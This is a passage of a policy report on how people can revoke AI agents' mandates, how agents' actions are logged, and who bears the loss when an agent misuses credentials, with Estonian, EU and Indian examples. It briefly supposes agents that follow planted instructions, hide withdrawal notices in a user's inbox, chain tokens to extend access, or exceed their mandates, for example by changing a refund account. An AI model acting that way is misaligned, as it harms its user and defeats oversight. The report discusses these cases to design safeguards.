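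Short-lived credentials need no revocation list. An issuer could give Mari's agent an attestation that is valid for one hour and renew it every hour until she objects. The service only has to compare the expiry time with its clock. The issuer sees the renewals but not where the agent uses the attestation. However, the issuer must be online whenever a renewal is due, so an outage longer than the remaining validity stops every agent that depends on it.

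With a central register, the service checks whether the mandate still exists before each action. This method is the fastest and depends most on the register.

### Mari's morning

Suppose the tax board downloads the status of all mandates every evening at 22:00 and relies on the saved copy for 24 hours. A login session lasts 30 minutes, and the board checks the mandate only at login.

| Time | What happens |
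|---|---|
| 22:00 the evening before | The board saves the status of Mari's mandate as valid |
| 10:00 | Mari withdraws the mandate, and the register records this at once |
| 10:30 | The agent logs in and files the return, which the board accepts because its saved copy still shows a valid mandate |
| 21:59 | The agent logs in again |
| 22:00 | The board downloads the new status and refuses further logins under the mandate |
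| 22:29 | The last session ends |

Nobody has broken a rule or attacked anything, yet the agent could act for almost twelve and a half hours after Mari withdrew its authority. The general formula for the longest exposure is

*E* = *D* + *C* + *T* + *A*,

where

- *D* is the time from Mari's request until the register or issuer publishes the withdrawal;
- *C* is how long a service may rely on a saved status;
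- *T* is how long a session or token lasts without another check;
- *A* is the time from the last check of the session or token until the action is complete.

The delays add up because each can begin just before the previous one ends. A service may save the old status just before the withdrawal appears. The agent may then log in just before the saved status expires, and start an action just before the session closes. The exposure ends earlier if the mandate's end date comes first and the service enforces it.

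In the example, *D* is zero, *C* is 24 hours, *T* is half an hour and *A* is negligible, so the longest exposure is 24.5 hours. Mari's exposure was shorter because the saved copy was already twelve hours old. If the register also took 24 hours to publish her withdrawal, the maximum would be 48.5 hours. Shortening the session to ten minutes would hardly reduce the maximum, while downloading the status every hour would reduce it by 23 hours.

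For a short-lived credential, its lifetime *L* takes the place of *C*. With a one-hour attestation and a half-hour session, withdrawal takes at most an hour and a half if the issuer stops renewing as soon as Mari asks.

A long exposure matters less for slow procedures. The tax board could accept a return at 10:30 and check the mandate again, with a fresh status, before it pays the refund. The board then needs to know when Mari withdrew the mandate, which a single bit doesn't record. If the bit was 0 in one list and 1 in the next, she could have withdrawn the mandate before or after the filing. A register of mandates should therefore store the time of each withdrawal, which would also matter for deciding whether the filing binds her.

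### The rules in the three systems

| Measure | Time limit in the rules | Does it stop one agent and spare the person? |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia: revoke a certificate | Publication within 24 hours of the request | No |
| Estonia: withdraw a mandate in Pääsuke | None stated | Yes, if the mandate covers only that agent or its company |
| EU: revoke a wallet | Set by the wallet provider | No |
| EU: revoke a qualified attestation | Publication within 24 hours of the request | Yes, if the attestation covers only that agent |
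| EU: let a short-lived attestation expire | At most 24 hours | Yes, on the same condition |
| India: lock biometrics or the Aadhaar number | None stated | No |

#### Estonia

eIDAS sets the 24-hour limit for certificates. The revocation takes effect when the provider publishes it, and nobody can reverse it. The issuer of an Estonian credential revokes the login and signing certificates together, so Mari loses both.

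Suspension is gentler because the certificate is invalid only while the suspension lasts. Under the eIDAS text on EUR-Lex, member states may let people suspend a qualified certificate, and anyone who checks its status must be able to see that it is suspended. eIDAS sets no maximum length, so that depends on national rules and the provider. EuroCert, for instance, allows seven days. Suspension makes sense if Mari can't find her card or suspects that the agent has seen her PIN. However, she can't use that credential in the meantime, and suspending it doesn't affect an agent with its own key.

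Withdrawing a mandate is more precise. According to RIA, company representatives can revoke mandates in Pääsuke, the central mandate system, and connected services can query it for valid mandates. A service that queries Pääsuke directly should detect a withdrawal almost at once. But in the process RIA describes for developers, the service runs this query after the user logs in. An accountant who logged in at 9:50 could therefore keep working after her client withdraws the mandate at 10:00, unless the service checks again.

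The state wants a stricter rule for agents. Under the principles of RIA's Aruait project, people must be able to withdraw permissions, and withdrawal must prevent further actions under those permissions. Taken literally, this would rule out both the saved status and the unchecked session in Mari's example, but so far it is only a design principle.

#### The EU wallet

Revoking the whole wallet is the bluntest option, and it may also be slow. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2979* (2024), as amended in July 2026, lets each wallet provider set its own timeframe for revocation in a public policy. The provider must notify the user within 24 hours after revoking the wallet, but this deadline doesn't apply to the revocation itself.

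The identity data in the wallet are a separate object with their own issuer. If the data are valid for more than 24 hours, their issuer must check at least once every 24 hours whether the wallet has been revoked and, if it has, revoke the data too. A service that checks only the identity data could therefore accept them for another day after the wallet is revoked, plus however long it keeps a saved status. Mari can avoid this delay by also asking the issuer to revoke the data, which *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2977* (2024) obliges it to do at her explicit request.

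She can make the request to the wallet provider without a working wallet, because the provider must offer a way to identify her that doesn't depend on it. This matters if she has lost her phone or an agent has taken control of it. Italy's specification, in *Wallet Instance Revocation*, lets users revoke a wallet through a web portal and requires an alert through a separate channel, such as email or text message. An agent that manages Mari's inbox could hide the email from her, so a text message to a phone the agent can't read would be safer.

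In principle, revoking a mandate attestation is the right way to stop one agent, because it leaves the wallet intact. The 24-hour publication limit for certificates also applies to qualified attestations. However, there are three complications.

The first is who may request revocation. The European Commission's *Reglamento de Ejecución (UE) 2026/1735 de la Comisión* (2026), the Spanish text of another July amendment, requires a provider to revoke an attestation when the person it was issued to or, where applicable, its subject requests this. If a company holds an attestation that it may file Mari's return, the company can ask. It is less clear that Mari can, because although she granted the mandate, the attestation's subject may be the company. The previous version, reproduced in *EUDI Wallet*, also required revocation in situations named in the provider's own policy, but the amendment dropped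 this. The list is a minimum, so a provider may still accept requests from people who grant mandates. A state that wants to use attestations as mandates for agents should require providers to do so.

Services may also fail to check whether an attestation has been revoked. eIDAS makes receiving services responsible for validating what they receive, but for mdoc, one of the wallet's main formats, the European Commission makes checking the revocation list optional. If the Portuguese tax office never checks, *C* is effectively the rest of the attestation's life. An optional check may be tolerable for proof of age, since someone who has reached a minimum age will always meet it, but it is a poor rule for a mandate, because the person who granted it may change their mind.

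Finally, attestations under these rules can be revoked permanently but not suspended. To stop her agent for a weekend, Mari would have to revoke its attestation and get a new one on Monday.

Short-lived attestations avoid most of this problem. Providers don't have to revoke an attestation that is valid for 24 hours or less, and Mari only has to get the provider to stop renewing it. This exemption is probably not a loophole, because a provider may take up to 24 hours to publish a revocation anyway, and services may then rely on an old list for even longer. An hour-long attestation is safer for an agent's mandate than a year-long one that someone has to remember to check.

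#### Aadhaar

Aadhaar has locks instead of revocable mandates. Under UIDAI's 2021 regulations, Asha can lock her biometrics, and every fingerprint, iris or face check against the database then returns "No". She can unlock them temporarily, until the transaction is complete or UIDAI's time limit runs out, whichever comes first. She can also lock her Aadhaar number, so that any request using it fails.

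Neither lock is designed to stop agents, and an agent could get around both. It will more likely use one-time codes, which the biometric lock doesn't affect. Locking the number may help more, but UIDAI still lets holders authenticate with their virtual ID. If Asha's agent knows her virtual ID and can read the inbox where her codes arrive, it can continue. Her best option is to cut off its access to her email and messages, which she can do without UIDAI.

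The locks also don't affect services that have already accepted her identity. If the agent has opened a bank account and is still logged in, Asha has to deal with the bank.

Still, the biometric lock stays closed by default and opens briefly for a particular purpose, and that one feature is worth copying. Mari's mandate could also stay dormant for most of the year and become active only on the evenings when she has work for the agent. She would then have much less to withdraw in an emergency.

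### Helpers

If Mari's mandate allows helpers, stopping the main agent should stop them too. Saavedra Martinez requires the service to check that nobody has revoked any link in the chain from Mari to the agent making the request. A service that checks only the last link would accept a helper whose own grant has not been revoked, even though the agent that appointed it no longer has authority. Pääsuke avoids this for mandates that people pass on, because ending the first mandate ends the later ones in the same transaction.

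Tokens can undo this protection. Suppose a token lasts an hour and the agent exchanges it for a helper's token in the last minute. If the server issues the new token for a full hour without looking at the mandate again, the helper can do the same for a second helper. With *n* tokens in a row, the exposure grows from *D* + *C* + *T* + *A* to

*D* + *C* + *nT* + *A*.

If *n* has no limit, the agents could keep exchanging tokens until the mandate expires. The server can prevent this by looking up the mandate at each exchange or by never letting a new token expire later than the one it replaces. The second method uses fewer resources and works even when the register is down.

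### Half-finished and finished acts

A withdrawal may arrive while the agent is in the middle of an action. If the agent starts filling in the tax return at 9:55 and submits it at 10:05, the tax board should check the mandate at 10:05. If the board checked only when the agent opened the form, *A* would be as long as the agent takes to fill it in, which could be hours for an overnight task.

Payments are harder because several institutions take part. Under EU payment rules, a payer generally can't cancel an order once the bank has received it. If the agent orders a payment at 9:59, withdrawing its authority at 10:00 probably won't stop the payment, even if the bank doesn't send the money until 10:05. The bank should refuse new orders from the agent and tell Mari which earlier payments are still in progress. It should also keep its record of what the agent has spent, which it may need to sort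 out those payments.

Revocation can't undo other acts that are already complete. Mari can correct a wrong tax return, but she can't take back the tax data that the agent sent to a company. A contract that she signed on the agent's advice stays signed even if she revokes her certificate the next day. The only protection in such cases is to delay the act. The tax board could notify Mari of a new refund account and wait a day before using it. The delay works only if the board checks the mandate again before the change takes effect, using a status issued after the waiting period.

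### Why services don't simply check every time

Live checks make *C* zero, so it is tempting to require them everywhere. They have two costs.

A failure of the register stops everyone who depends on it. A register that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes a month. If the outage falls on the evening of 30 April, agents with valid mandates can't file. Saavedra Martinez would have the service refuse any request whose status it can't establish, and accepts that this makes the system less available. The paper allows limited grace periods, but only for matters the policy explicitly marks as non-critical.

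Refusing agents when the register is down is easier to defend than refusing people, because Mari can still log in and file the return herself. Her own access doesn't depend on a mandate. She loses some time, but accepting every agent during an outage would give an attacker a reason to cause one. Refusal does hurt people who rely on an agent because they find the forms difficult, so it would be sensible to extend the deadline too.

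Live checks also reduce privacy. A query about Mari's mandate reveals that her agent is active, where and when. If every service queried one register before every action, the register's logs would record her dealings with the tax board, her bank and her doctor. eIDAS forbids providers of attestations from obtaining data that would let them track how people use those attestations, unless the user explicitly agrees. Live queries to the provider about individual attestations are hard to reconcile with that rule, which helps explain why the EU chose status lists. Saavedra Martinez suggests sending status queries in batches or through an intermediary. Batches hide the timing but add delay, and an intermediary hides which service sent the query only if it keeps no record itself.

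Estonia can avoid much of this trade-off because its services may keep their own mandates. If the tax board stores Mari's tax mandate, it can check the mandate before every action without asking anyone else. The board learns nothing new from this check because it already knows who is filing. Pääsuke only has to forward her withdrawal. If that message gets lost, the board might never find out, so it should also compare its copy with Pääsuke's record at regular intervals, and Mari should see in the portal whether the board has confirmed the withdrawal.

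Where a service has to check the status elsewhere, it makes sense to set *C* according to the action the agent requests. An hour-old status is good enough for reading last year's tax return. Submitting a new return might require a status from the last few minutes. Changing the refund account might require a live check, with the service refusing the change if the register doesn't respond.

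## Can the records show whether the person or the agent acted?

Suppose Mari's refund has not arrived by June, and the tax board says it went to an account she doesn't recognise. Withdrawing her agent's mandate won't help now. She needs to know whether the agent changed the account number and, if so, why the tax board allowed it. The board's records can show this only if the agent had its own credential. If the agent used Mari's login, even a complete, unaltered log contains only her name.

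### What a record should contain

A useful entry for a single request could look like this:

```
time       13 April 2027, 03:12
person     Mari's personal code
agent      Mari's agent code, public key K
mandate    number 17, version 2
request    change refund account to the one ending in 4821
decision   refused, no grant covers this action
approval   none
```

The entry includes the agent's key because several agents may share one code. It includes the version of the mandate because Mari may change her mandate later. If she widened it in May, an investigator who read only the current text in June might conclude that it had covered the April request too. A service's rules can also change, so Blackburn and colleagues number the versions of both the mandate and the rules. A reviewer can then work out which rules led to a decision.

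If Mari approved the request, the entry should also record what she approved, including the account number. The log should include refused requests too. They do no harm by themselves, but several attempts to change a refund account in one night are a good reason to stop an agent before it finds another way.

The tax board doesn't see what Mari told her agent or which letters the agent read, so it can't record them. That information is in the agent's transcript, which is stored on her laptop or by the company that runs the agent. An investigator would need the transcript to tell a misunderstanding from an instruction planted by a fraudster. In the Philadelphia case, the police website's records held the false tip, but only Anthropic's transcripts could show where it came from.

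### How a hash chain protects a log

Whoever runs an ordinary log can edit it. A hash chain makes later edits detectable by including the hash of each entry in the calculation for the next one. For entry *e_i*, the new hash is

*h_i* = H(*h_(i−1)*, *e_i*).

Suppose a gateway between Mari's agent and the services logs the agent's three requests from April. The hashes here are invented and much shorter than real ones.

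| Entry | Previous hash | New hash |
|---|---|---|
| 5 April: pay €250, allowed | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 12 April: pay €100, refused | 7c1e | a94b |
| 13 April: change refund account, refused | a94b | 51d0 |

If the gateway's operator later changes "refused" to "allowed" in the second entry, that entry's hash is no longer a94b and no longer matches the third entry. The operator could hide the change by recalculating both hashes, since that requires no secret. To make this detectable, the gateway can send the latest hash to an outside time-stamping service, which signs it together with the time. Once the service has signed 51d0, a rewritten chain will end in a different hash from the signed one.

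The time stamp proves that these three entries existed by a certain time and that nobody has altered them since, but not that they were true, because the operator could have written a false entry. If the agent signs its requests, the log can also show that someone used the agent's key, though the key may have been stolen.

The log also doesn't show what anyone understood or intended. The entry for 5 April shows that the mandate covered a payment of €250, but the agent may have misread the bill. Mari's signature on the mandate shows that someone used her signing key. It is good evidence that she agreed, but she may have signed without reading the grants, or wanted something that the grants don't express.

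### Mandato's evidence log

Mandato, whose gateway enforces signed mandates, combines most of these elements. Each log record contains the time, the request, the versions of the mandates that applied, the decision, the result of every check and the chain hash. An investigator could therefore see that the gateway refused the €100 payment and that the payment had failed the check on the total.

Racioppi avoids storing every sensitive value in the log. For example, the log can hold a hash of an account number, and Mari can reveal the number if there is a dispute. The hash input should include a random number, as in the EU wallet's mdoc format.

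The system also periodically creates a checkpoint for a batch of records. It hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, called a Merkle root, is left. A time-stamping service signs this root. Proving that one record belongs to a batch of *n* takes about log₂ *n* hashes, or 20 for a million records. Mari could prove to the tax board that a refused request was in the log without revealing everything else her agent did that month.

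Racioppi plans to use qualified time stamps, which have a legal presumption of integrity in the EU, so anyone disputing the data would have to show that the data had changed. A later stage would add sealed extracts from the log for use in audits and legal proceedings.

People correct a record by adding a new one and leaving the original unedited. If Mari later approves of something the gateway refused, she signs a new record and the refusal stays in the log. Blackburn and colleagues similarly put later disputes and reversals in a supplement linked to the original record.

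The log's weak point is missing records. Racioppi writes that an auditor could verify the log's completeness without trusting the operator, but concedes that an operator could suppress a record before the next checkpoint. The concession seems right, since a hash chain can't reveal an entry that was never added to it. With hourly checkpoints, an operator would have up to an hour to omit a record. More frequent checkpoints would shorten that period, and a second party could co-sign the records.

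Comparing the gateway's log with the services' logs is a better test. Racioppi plans to do this while deliberately causing restarts and outages, and would treat any request without a matching record as a defect. The comparison would also reveal an agent's requests that bypassed the gateway, for instance through Mari's open browser session, but the service would have recorded those under her name.

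### What the existing systems record

| Record | Who can read it | How long it lasts | Would it reveal an agent using the person's credentials? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Road message logs | The organisations that exchanged the message | Varies | No |
| Estonia's data tracker | The person, in the state portal or app | Three years under the bill | No |
| EU wallet's transaction log | The user, and the provider with the user's consent | Depends on EU and national law | No, though the user may notice a strange entry |
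| UIDAI's authentication history | The holder | Six months | No |
| The Aadhaar log at a bank or other service | The service, and the holder for two years | Two years, then at least five in an archive | No |

#### X-Road

When an organisation queries a register over X-Road, both log the exchange with a time stamp, and nothing is stored centrally, according to the software company Nortal. So if a city deletes a query from its own log, the register still has a copy with the city's signature.

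That makes the logs good evidence in a dispute between two organisations, but weaker evidence about a person. Only the requesting organisation vouches for the user's code, and it would record Mari's code even if an agent were acting in her session.

X-Road's message logs also miss a lot of activity. *X-Road Logs Explained*, from NIIS, the institute that maintains the software, points out that people and programs also reach personal data through a system's own screens, mobile apps and direct connections, which the message logs don't cover. For example, changing a refund account on the tax board's own website may not produce an X-Road message.

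Members of the public can't use Estonia's open X-Road statistics to tell whether a person or an agent acted. According to Nortal's *Methodology & limits*, the statistics include the number of requests per organisation and service and rough response times, but not the data exchanged.

#### The data tracker

Estonia's data tracker lets people check who has looked at their data, when and why. Justice and Digital Affairs Minister Liisa Pakosta said the tracker has helped uncover several cases of misuse and a cyberattack, according to Daily Baltic.

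Joining is voluntary, and only 22 databases have done so. One reason may be the work involved, since RIA's *Data tracker* explains that each database owner has to build the service that supplies the entries. On 26 November 2026 the government approved a bill that would make joining compulsory for more than 300 databases by the end of 2030. Most could join during 2027, according to *Andmejälgija muutub kõigile riigiasutustele kohustuslikuks* (Tähismaa, 2026) in the newspaper Lõunaeestlane. The bill still has to pass parliament.

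The bill makes the agency that requested the data responsible for the entry, because it knows why it asked. If the recipient is a private company, the state database supplies the entry instead. Queries from a criminal investigation become visible only after the investigation ends.

People would be able to see entries for three years, or for less time if the rules of a particular database set a shorter period for keeping its query logs. *Avaliku teabe seaduse ja teiste seaduste muutmise seaduse eelnõu seletuskiri* (Sepp, Aas, Jakobson and colleagues, 2026), the July version of the bill's explanatory memorandum, derives the three years from the limit for claiming damages from the state. But the tracker's period starts when the entry appears in the portal, while the period for a claim starts when the victim knows, or should know, about the damage and who caused it. Someone who learns of misuse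 in the fourth year might therefore still have a claim but no longer find the entry.

The tracker is built for monitoring the state, so it is poorly suited to monitoring one's own agent. It records queries for data, so it would not record an agent changing a refund account. When an agent only reads data, the portal makes the same queries as it would for Mari, so the tracker can't show which of them acted.

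An entry could in principle mention the agent. *Soovitusi Andmejälgija rakendamiseks* (2018), RIA's advice to organisations that use the tracker, covers explanations that are fixed, generated for each query or typed in by hand. A generated explanation could state that Mari's agent made the query, if the portal had that information. The law might also need a small change. Sepp and colleagues list the personal data the tracker may process as the names and personal codes of the person whose data it is and the person who made the query. They don't mention agent codes, which are the subject of a separate bill.

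Mari also has to remember to check the records. In *State Registry Data Access Notifications for Estonian eID Holders*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Tartu, Statsenko (2025) set out to build an app that notifies people of new entries. If Mari got a notification at three in the morning, she would at least know that something was reading her data while she slept.

#### The EU wallet

eIDAS requires every wallet to give its user a log of all transactions. Under the Commission's 2024 rules, each entry contains at least the date and time, the service involved, and the types of data it requested and received. The wallet also has to log signatures and transactions that failed, with the reason for the failure. The wallet provider may read the log only where its service requires this and the user has explicitly agreed.

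The wallet's log is probably the best existing record for seeing what an agent has disclosed, because it covers every service in one place and belongs to the user. But its required fields don't include who unlocked the wallet. If Mari has told an agent her PIN, its entries look the same as hers, and she can tell them apart only by remembering what she did herself. The log also doesn't cover what happens after a login. It would show that her wallet identified her to the tax board on 13 April, but not that someone then changed the refund account.

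#### Aadhaar

India splits the record of an Aadhaar check between UIDAI and the organisation that requested the check. UIDAI keeps its part for six months. Holders can look up their checks from that period, 50 at a time, according to UIDAI's *What is Aadhaar Authentication history?* According to Zee Business' *UIDAI*, they need a registered mobile number and can see each check's method, date and time, transaction number, result and any error code, along with the organisation's name.

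If an agent enters Asha's one-time code on a bank's website, the entry she sees records a successful check by one-time code, but not who entered the code. If she has only ever used her fingerprint, though, a successful check by code should make her suspicious.

UIDAI is not allowed to store the purpose of a check, so Asha has to ask the bank. Under the 2021 regulations, the bank logs the request and the result, what it told her about the purpose, and her consent. She may see this log for two years. The bank then archives it for five years, or longer if other laws require it, and then deletes it unless a court order or pending dispute prevents this. The bank may share the log with anyone other than Asha only to resolve complaints and disputes or on the order of a High Court judge or a higher court. The December 2025 amendment didn't change these rules.

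The consent record could mislead an investigator, because it looks the same if an agent ticked the box.

Offline checks leave less evidence. A hotel that accepts data from the Aadhaar app doesn't have to keep a log, and may keep one only with the guest's consent. It must notify the guest of each check, but an agent that manages the guest's messages could hide the notice.

#### Guessing from the circumstances

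When the credential doesn't distinguish a person from an agent, investigators have to rely on other signs. Fifty form fields filled in within two seconds suggest software, but password managers and ordinary browsers also fill in forms, and an agent could work at a human pace. A login from a data centre suggests an agent that a company runs, but an agent on Mari's laptop uses the same internet connection as she does. Such signs may persuade a court in a particular case, but a state shouldn't depend on them when it could give agents their own keys.

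### Does the EU's AI Act require a log?

The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and Racioppi presents Mandato's log as a way to meet this duty. The duty probably doesn't cover an agent like Mari's. Apart from certain regulated products, a system generally counts as high-risk only if its intended use is on a list in the Act. The list includes assessing people's creditworthiness and deciding on their public benefits, but not helping people with their own tax returns.

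The EU's 2026 amendments also postponed the duties for listed uses from August 2026 to December 2027. Even then, Mari would have no duties as a user, because the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The company that sells her the agent can't rely on that exemption, but the logging duty would apply only if its system were high-risk.

If a bank uses AI to assess a loan application from Mari's agent, the bank's own system could be high-risk. Its logs would then have to help identify risks and monitor the system, but the Act doesn't require them to show who instructed the agent or which mandate it had. So even a broader list of high-risk uses wouldn't by itself produce the record that Mari needs in June. Estonia would do better to require any service that accepts agent codes to keep such a record.

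### A record of a person's life

The strongest reason not to keep such records is that they would reveal a great deal about Mari. An agent that does most of her paperwork deals with her doctor, bank, employer and perhaps a divorce lawyer. Its log would include things she considered but didn't do, such as a loan she asked about or a clinic where she nearly booked an appointment, along with everything she did. A complete log would also gather in one place the traces that would be spread across many if she handled these things herself.

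Even without a central log, a persistent identifier lets someone link records from different services into much the same picture. The police, a hacker or a jealous partner with access to the combined records could learn more than they could from any single service.

These are good reasons to limit the records, but not to do without them. With no record, Mari couldn't prove that her agent had exceeded its mandate, and a dishonest person could blame an agent for their own actions. Each of the three main ways to reduce the exposure makes an investigator's work harder.

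#### A different identifier for each service

A register could give every service *s* its own identifier for Mari's agent, calculated from the agent code *a* and a secret key *k*:

*id_s* = H(*k*, *a*, *s*).

A bank always sees the same identifier for an agent, so it can recognise that agent, but a pharmacy sees a different identifier for the same agent. Aadhaar's tokens already work similarly for people.

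If the agent misbehaves at five services, an investigator can't connect the five logs without help from whoever holds *k*. Getting that help takes time and probably a court order. The holder of *k* is also a tempting target, because anyone who steals the key and knows the agent codes can link all the logs.

In Estonia, the method would mainly protect Mari from private companies that don't know her personal code, since other services could still match their records by that code.

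#### Logs that the user keeps

The EU wallet keeps its log for the user, and Mari's agent could do the same with its transcript and its record of requests, so that nobody else could browse them.

But an investigator would depend on Mari's cooperation, and she may have something to hide. She could also lose the log along with her phone, or the agent could delete it. A time-stamping service could hold the latest hash of the log, which reveals nothing useful about the log's contents. Mari then couldn't remove an entry undetected before handing the log over, but she could still refuse to hand it over or claim that she had lost it.

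#### Deleting records sooner

Deleting records after a fixed period is the simplest protection, but people often discover misuse late. If an agent opens a bank account in Asha's name in January and she first hears of it in September, UIDAI will normally have deleted its record. The bank still has its log, but without UIDAI's record she may not know which bank to ask.

A single retention period for all log entries is therefore a poor choice. After a few months, a service could delete the entry for an agent that read last year's tax return, but keep the entry for a changed refund account for as long as anyone can dispute the payment. A chained log allows this if it contains only hashes of the sensitive values. The service can delete the values and the random numbers used in the hashes, and the chain still verifies. The remaining record shows that an agent with a certain key made a request under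 a certain mandate, but an investigator can no longer find out which account it chose.

The tax board should keep the complete entry for each request it receives, since it needs to know whose return it accepted and who submitted it. It doesn't need records of the agent's dealings with anyone else. Mari could keep the combined log and reveal single entries if there is a dispute. An investigation across several services would be slower than with a central log, but most disputes about a refund account involve only one service.

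## Who bears the loss when an agent misuses the credentials?

Suppose the records establish in June that Mari's agent changed the refund account and €1,200 went to a stranger. If nobody can recover the money from the stranger, Mari, the tax board, her bank or the agent's developer has to bear the loss. No court seems to have decided a case like this yet, so the answer has to come from older rules about representatives, credentials and payments. Under most of these rules, the outcome depends largely on whether the tax board could see that an agent was acting and what Mari had allowed it to do.

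### When a representative binds someone else

Under the version of Estonia's General Part of the Civil Code Act in force until the end of 2023, a representative's act binds the person represented (the principal) if the representative acts in the principal's name and has authority to do so. The principal decides how far this actual authority extends. Riigi Teataja, the state gazette, publishes the Act in English.

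An accountant without actual authority can still bind Mari if all of these hold:

- the accountant's words or conduct lead the other party reasonably to believe that Mari has authorised her;
- Mari knows, or should know, that the accountant is acting as her representative;
- Mari lets her do so.

Under the doctrine of apparent authority, if Mari has watched the accountant order supplies in her name for a year, she can't reject the latest order just because she never granted a mandate.

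If the accountant has neither kind of authority, a contract she makes for Mari is void unless Mari approves it afterwards. The other party can ask Mari to approve it, and if she doesn't reply within two weeks, that counts as a refusal. If the accountant had authority for part of the deal, that part may still be valid. For example, if the accountant was allowed to buy one printer and ordered three, Mari might have to accept one.

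The accountant must compensate the other party for what it lost by believing she had authority. If she knew or should have known that she lacked it, she must also cover the loss from the deal falling through. She owes nothing if the other party knew or should have known that she lacked authority.

A representative can also act against the principal's interests while staying within her authority. Mari can then cancel the transaction only if the other party knew or should have known that the accountant was breaching her duties.

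Mari may withdraw authority at any time by telling the representative, the other party or the public. But if she announced the authority to the other party, it remains valid for that party until she withdraws it in the same way. A party that knew or should have known of the withdrawal can't rely on this rule. So if Mari registers a mandate with the tax board and later tells her agent in a chat window to stop, the board may still rely on the mandate.

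In English law, apparent authority requires the other party's belief to rest on something the principal said or did, so representatives can't create authority by claiming to have it. In Estonia, the representative's own conduct can create the belief, provided that the principal tolerated it. English law is also harsher on unauthorised representatives, who since *Collen v Wright* in 1857 have had to compensate the other party even if they honestly believed they had authority.

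FBT Gibbons' *The Authority Problem*, an article by an American law firm, applies the same categories to AI agents and warns that an authenticated transaction is not necessarily an authorised one. A written limit can be decisive, as the UK Supreme Court's April 2026 judgment in Mishcon de Reya's *Kession Capital v KVB Consultants* (2026) illustrates. A financial firm had restricted its representative to professional clients, and the court held that the firm was not responsible when the representative dealt with retail clients. (The judgment interprets a financial services statute, so it doesn't settle the general law of agency.)

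### A representative that nobody can sue

The rules on unauthorised representatives depend on the representative being able to pay. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it can't own anything or owe damages. If an agent orders goods without authority, the seller can't recover the loss from it, whereas they could recover it from an accountant who did the same.

One is to treat the agent as a tool, so that whatever it does counts as the user's own act. The UN's trade law commission takes this approach in a model law that countries may adopt, which UNCITRAL (2025) published with a guide. Its rules on attribution work as follows:

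1. If the parties to a contract have agreed on how to attribute the acts of an automated system, their agreement applies.
2. Otherwise, an act belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.
3. The user can't escape attribution merely because the result was unexpected.

Attribution only identifies the person behind the act. Other law determines whether that person has to pay. Countries may also adopt an optional rule for surprises, under which the other party can't rely on an act if

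- the user could not reasonably have expected it, and
- the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

The second condition suits mandates well, because a service that can read Mari's mandate knows what she expects. The first is more troublesome, because a seller could cite developers' published figures on how often their agents follow planted instructions and argue that anyone who uses such an agent should expect an occasional strange order. But the test concerns the particular action, so knowing that agents make mistakes in general probably shouldn't count against Mari.

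The model law covers contracts, but not tax returns or the relationship between users and the companies that supply their systems. Businesses could fill in the details by contract, and *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains terms for this purpose. The May 2026 version was still a working draft, and it wouldn't apply to consumers.

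The other approach is to apply the rules on representation by analogy, treating the agent like a human representative such as an accountant. Estonian law has a precedent for a representative who can't be made to pay. Minors may represent others, and a minor who exceeds her authority without her parents' consent owes the other party nothing. The precedent is only partial, because a minor can understand what the principal has asked of her and software can't.

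| What the agent did | If its acts count as the user's own | If representation rules apply by analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed within the mandate | The user is bound | The user is bound |
| Exceeded a mandate that the other party could see | The user may be able to reject the act under the optional rule | The user is not bound unless she approves |
| Exceeded a mandate that the other party couldn't see | The user is usually bound | The user is not bound without apparent authority, and the other party has nobody to sue |

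The two approaches differ most in the last row. Treating the agent as a tool seems fairer there, because Mari chose the agent and the seller could not have known its limits. Where the seller could see the mandate, both approaches can protect Mari, so a country's choice between them matters less.

### The user who shared a PIN or code

If Mari's agent logs in as Mari, the tax board does not see that a representative is acting for her. Courts have dealt with similar cases in which people used a relative's account.

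In a 2011 case before Germany's Federal Court of Justice, a man had used his wife's eBay account without her knowledge to offer catering equipment for sale. After the offer was withdrawn, a bidder claimed more than €30,000 from her. The court applied the rules on representation by analogy because the husband had acted under her name. It held that she was not bound, since she had neither authorised nor tolerated the sale, and storing a password carelessly does not by itself create a contract.

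Carelessness can still lead to other kinds of liability. Two years earlier, the same court had held that a man could be liable for infringements his wife committed through his eBay account, because he hadn't kept his login details safe.

In 2020, Norway's Supreme Court decided a case in which one spouse had used the other's BankID, the login and signature that Norwegian banks issue, to take out a loan. The court rejected the lender's claim for damages against the spouse whose identity had been misused.

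Mari's position would be weaker than that of these spouses, because she gave her agent the PIN on purpose. If she told it to file her taxes and it filed them badly, she could hardly argue that it used her login without permission. If it took out a loan, she would have a better case, since she never authorised or tolerated any borrowing. The lender could still claim that she caused its loss by breaking the rules on PINs. Courts have not settled whether someone who lets an agent use a PIN for taxes also takes on the risk that it will use the PIN for other things.

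She would also have trouble proving that the agent had acted, because only she would appear in the lender's log. A 2016 judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice might help her a little. In that case, a bank demanded money from a company after someone approved a €235,000 online transfer with the correct PIN and texted code. The court held that correct codes can count as initial evidence that the customer approved a payment, but only if the bank shows that its security system was practically impossible to overcome at the time and worked properly in that case. It also rejected a general presumption that misuse of online banking results from the customer's gross negligence.

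That reasoning was designed for customers who might have been hacked. A customer who admits that she gave her PIN to software has explained what happened and provided evidence that she broke her duties.

Since 2023, Norway's Financial Contracts Act has generally capped a customer's liability at 12,000 kroner when someone misuses their electronic signature to make a financial contract, even if the customer was grossly negligent. The cap doesn't apply if the customer deliberately broke their security duties and must have realised that this made misuse likely. Giving an agent a PIN might well fall under this exception.

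### The state and the issuers of credentials

Under Article 11 of *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), the eIDAS regulation, a member state that has notified an identity scheme to the EU is liable for damage if it intentionally or negligently fails to ensure that the identity data belong to the right person, or that services abroad can authenticate that person online. The issuer of the credential and the operator of the login procedure are each liable for failures in their own part of the process.

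These rules apply only to cross-border transactions, and none of them covers an agent that uses a genuine credential. Estonia might have to pay if it gave Mari's credential to someone else and that person used it at the Portuguese tax office. But the rules would not cover Mari's loss if she gave her PIN to an agent, because the credential would have worked as designed.

Under the current text of Article 13 of eIDAS on EUR-Lex, trust service providers that issue certificates and attestations are liable for damage they cause intentionally or negligently by breaking their duties under the regulation. Someone who sues a non-qualified provider must prove its intent or negligence, while a qualified provider must prove that it was not at fault.

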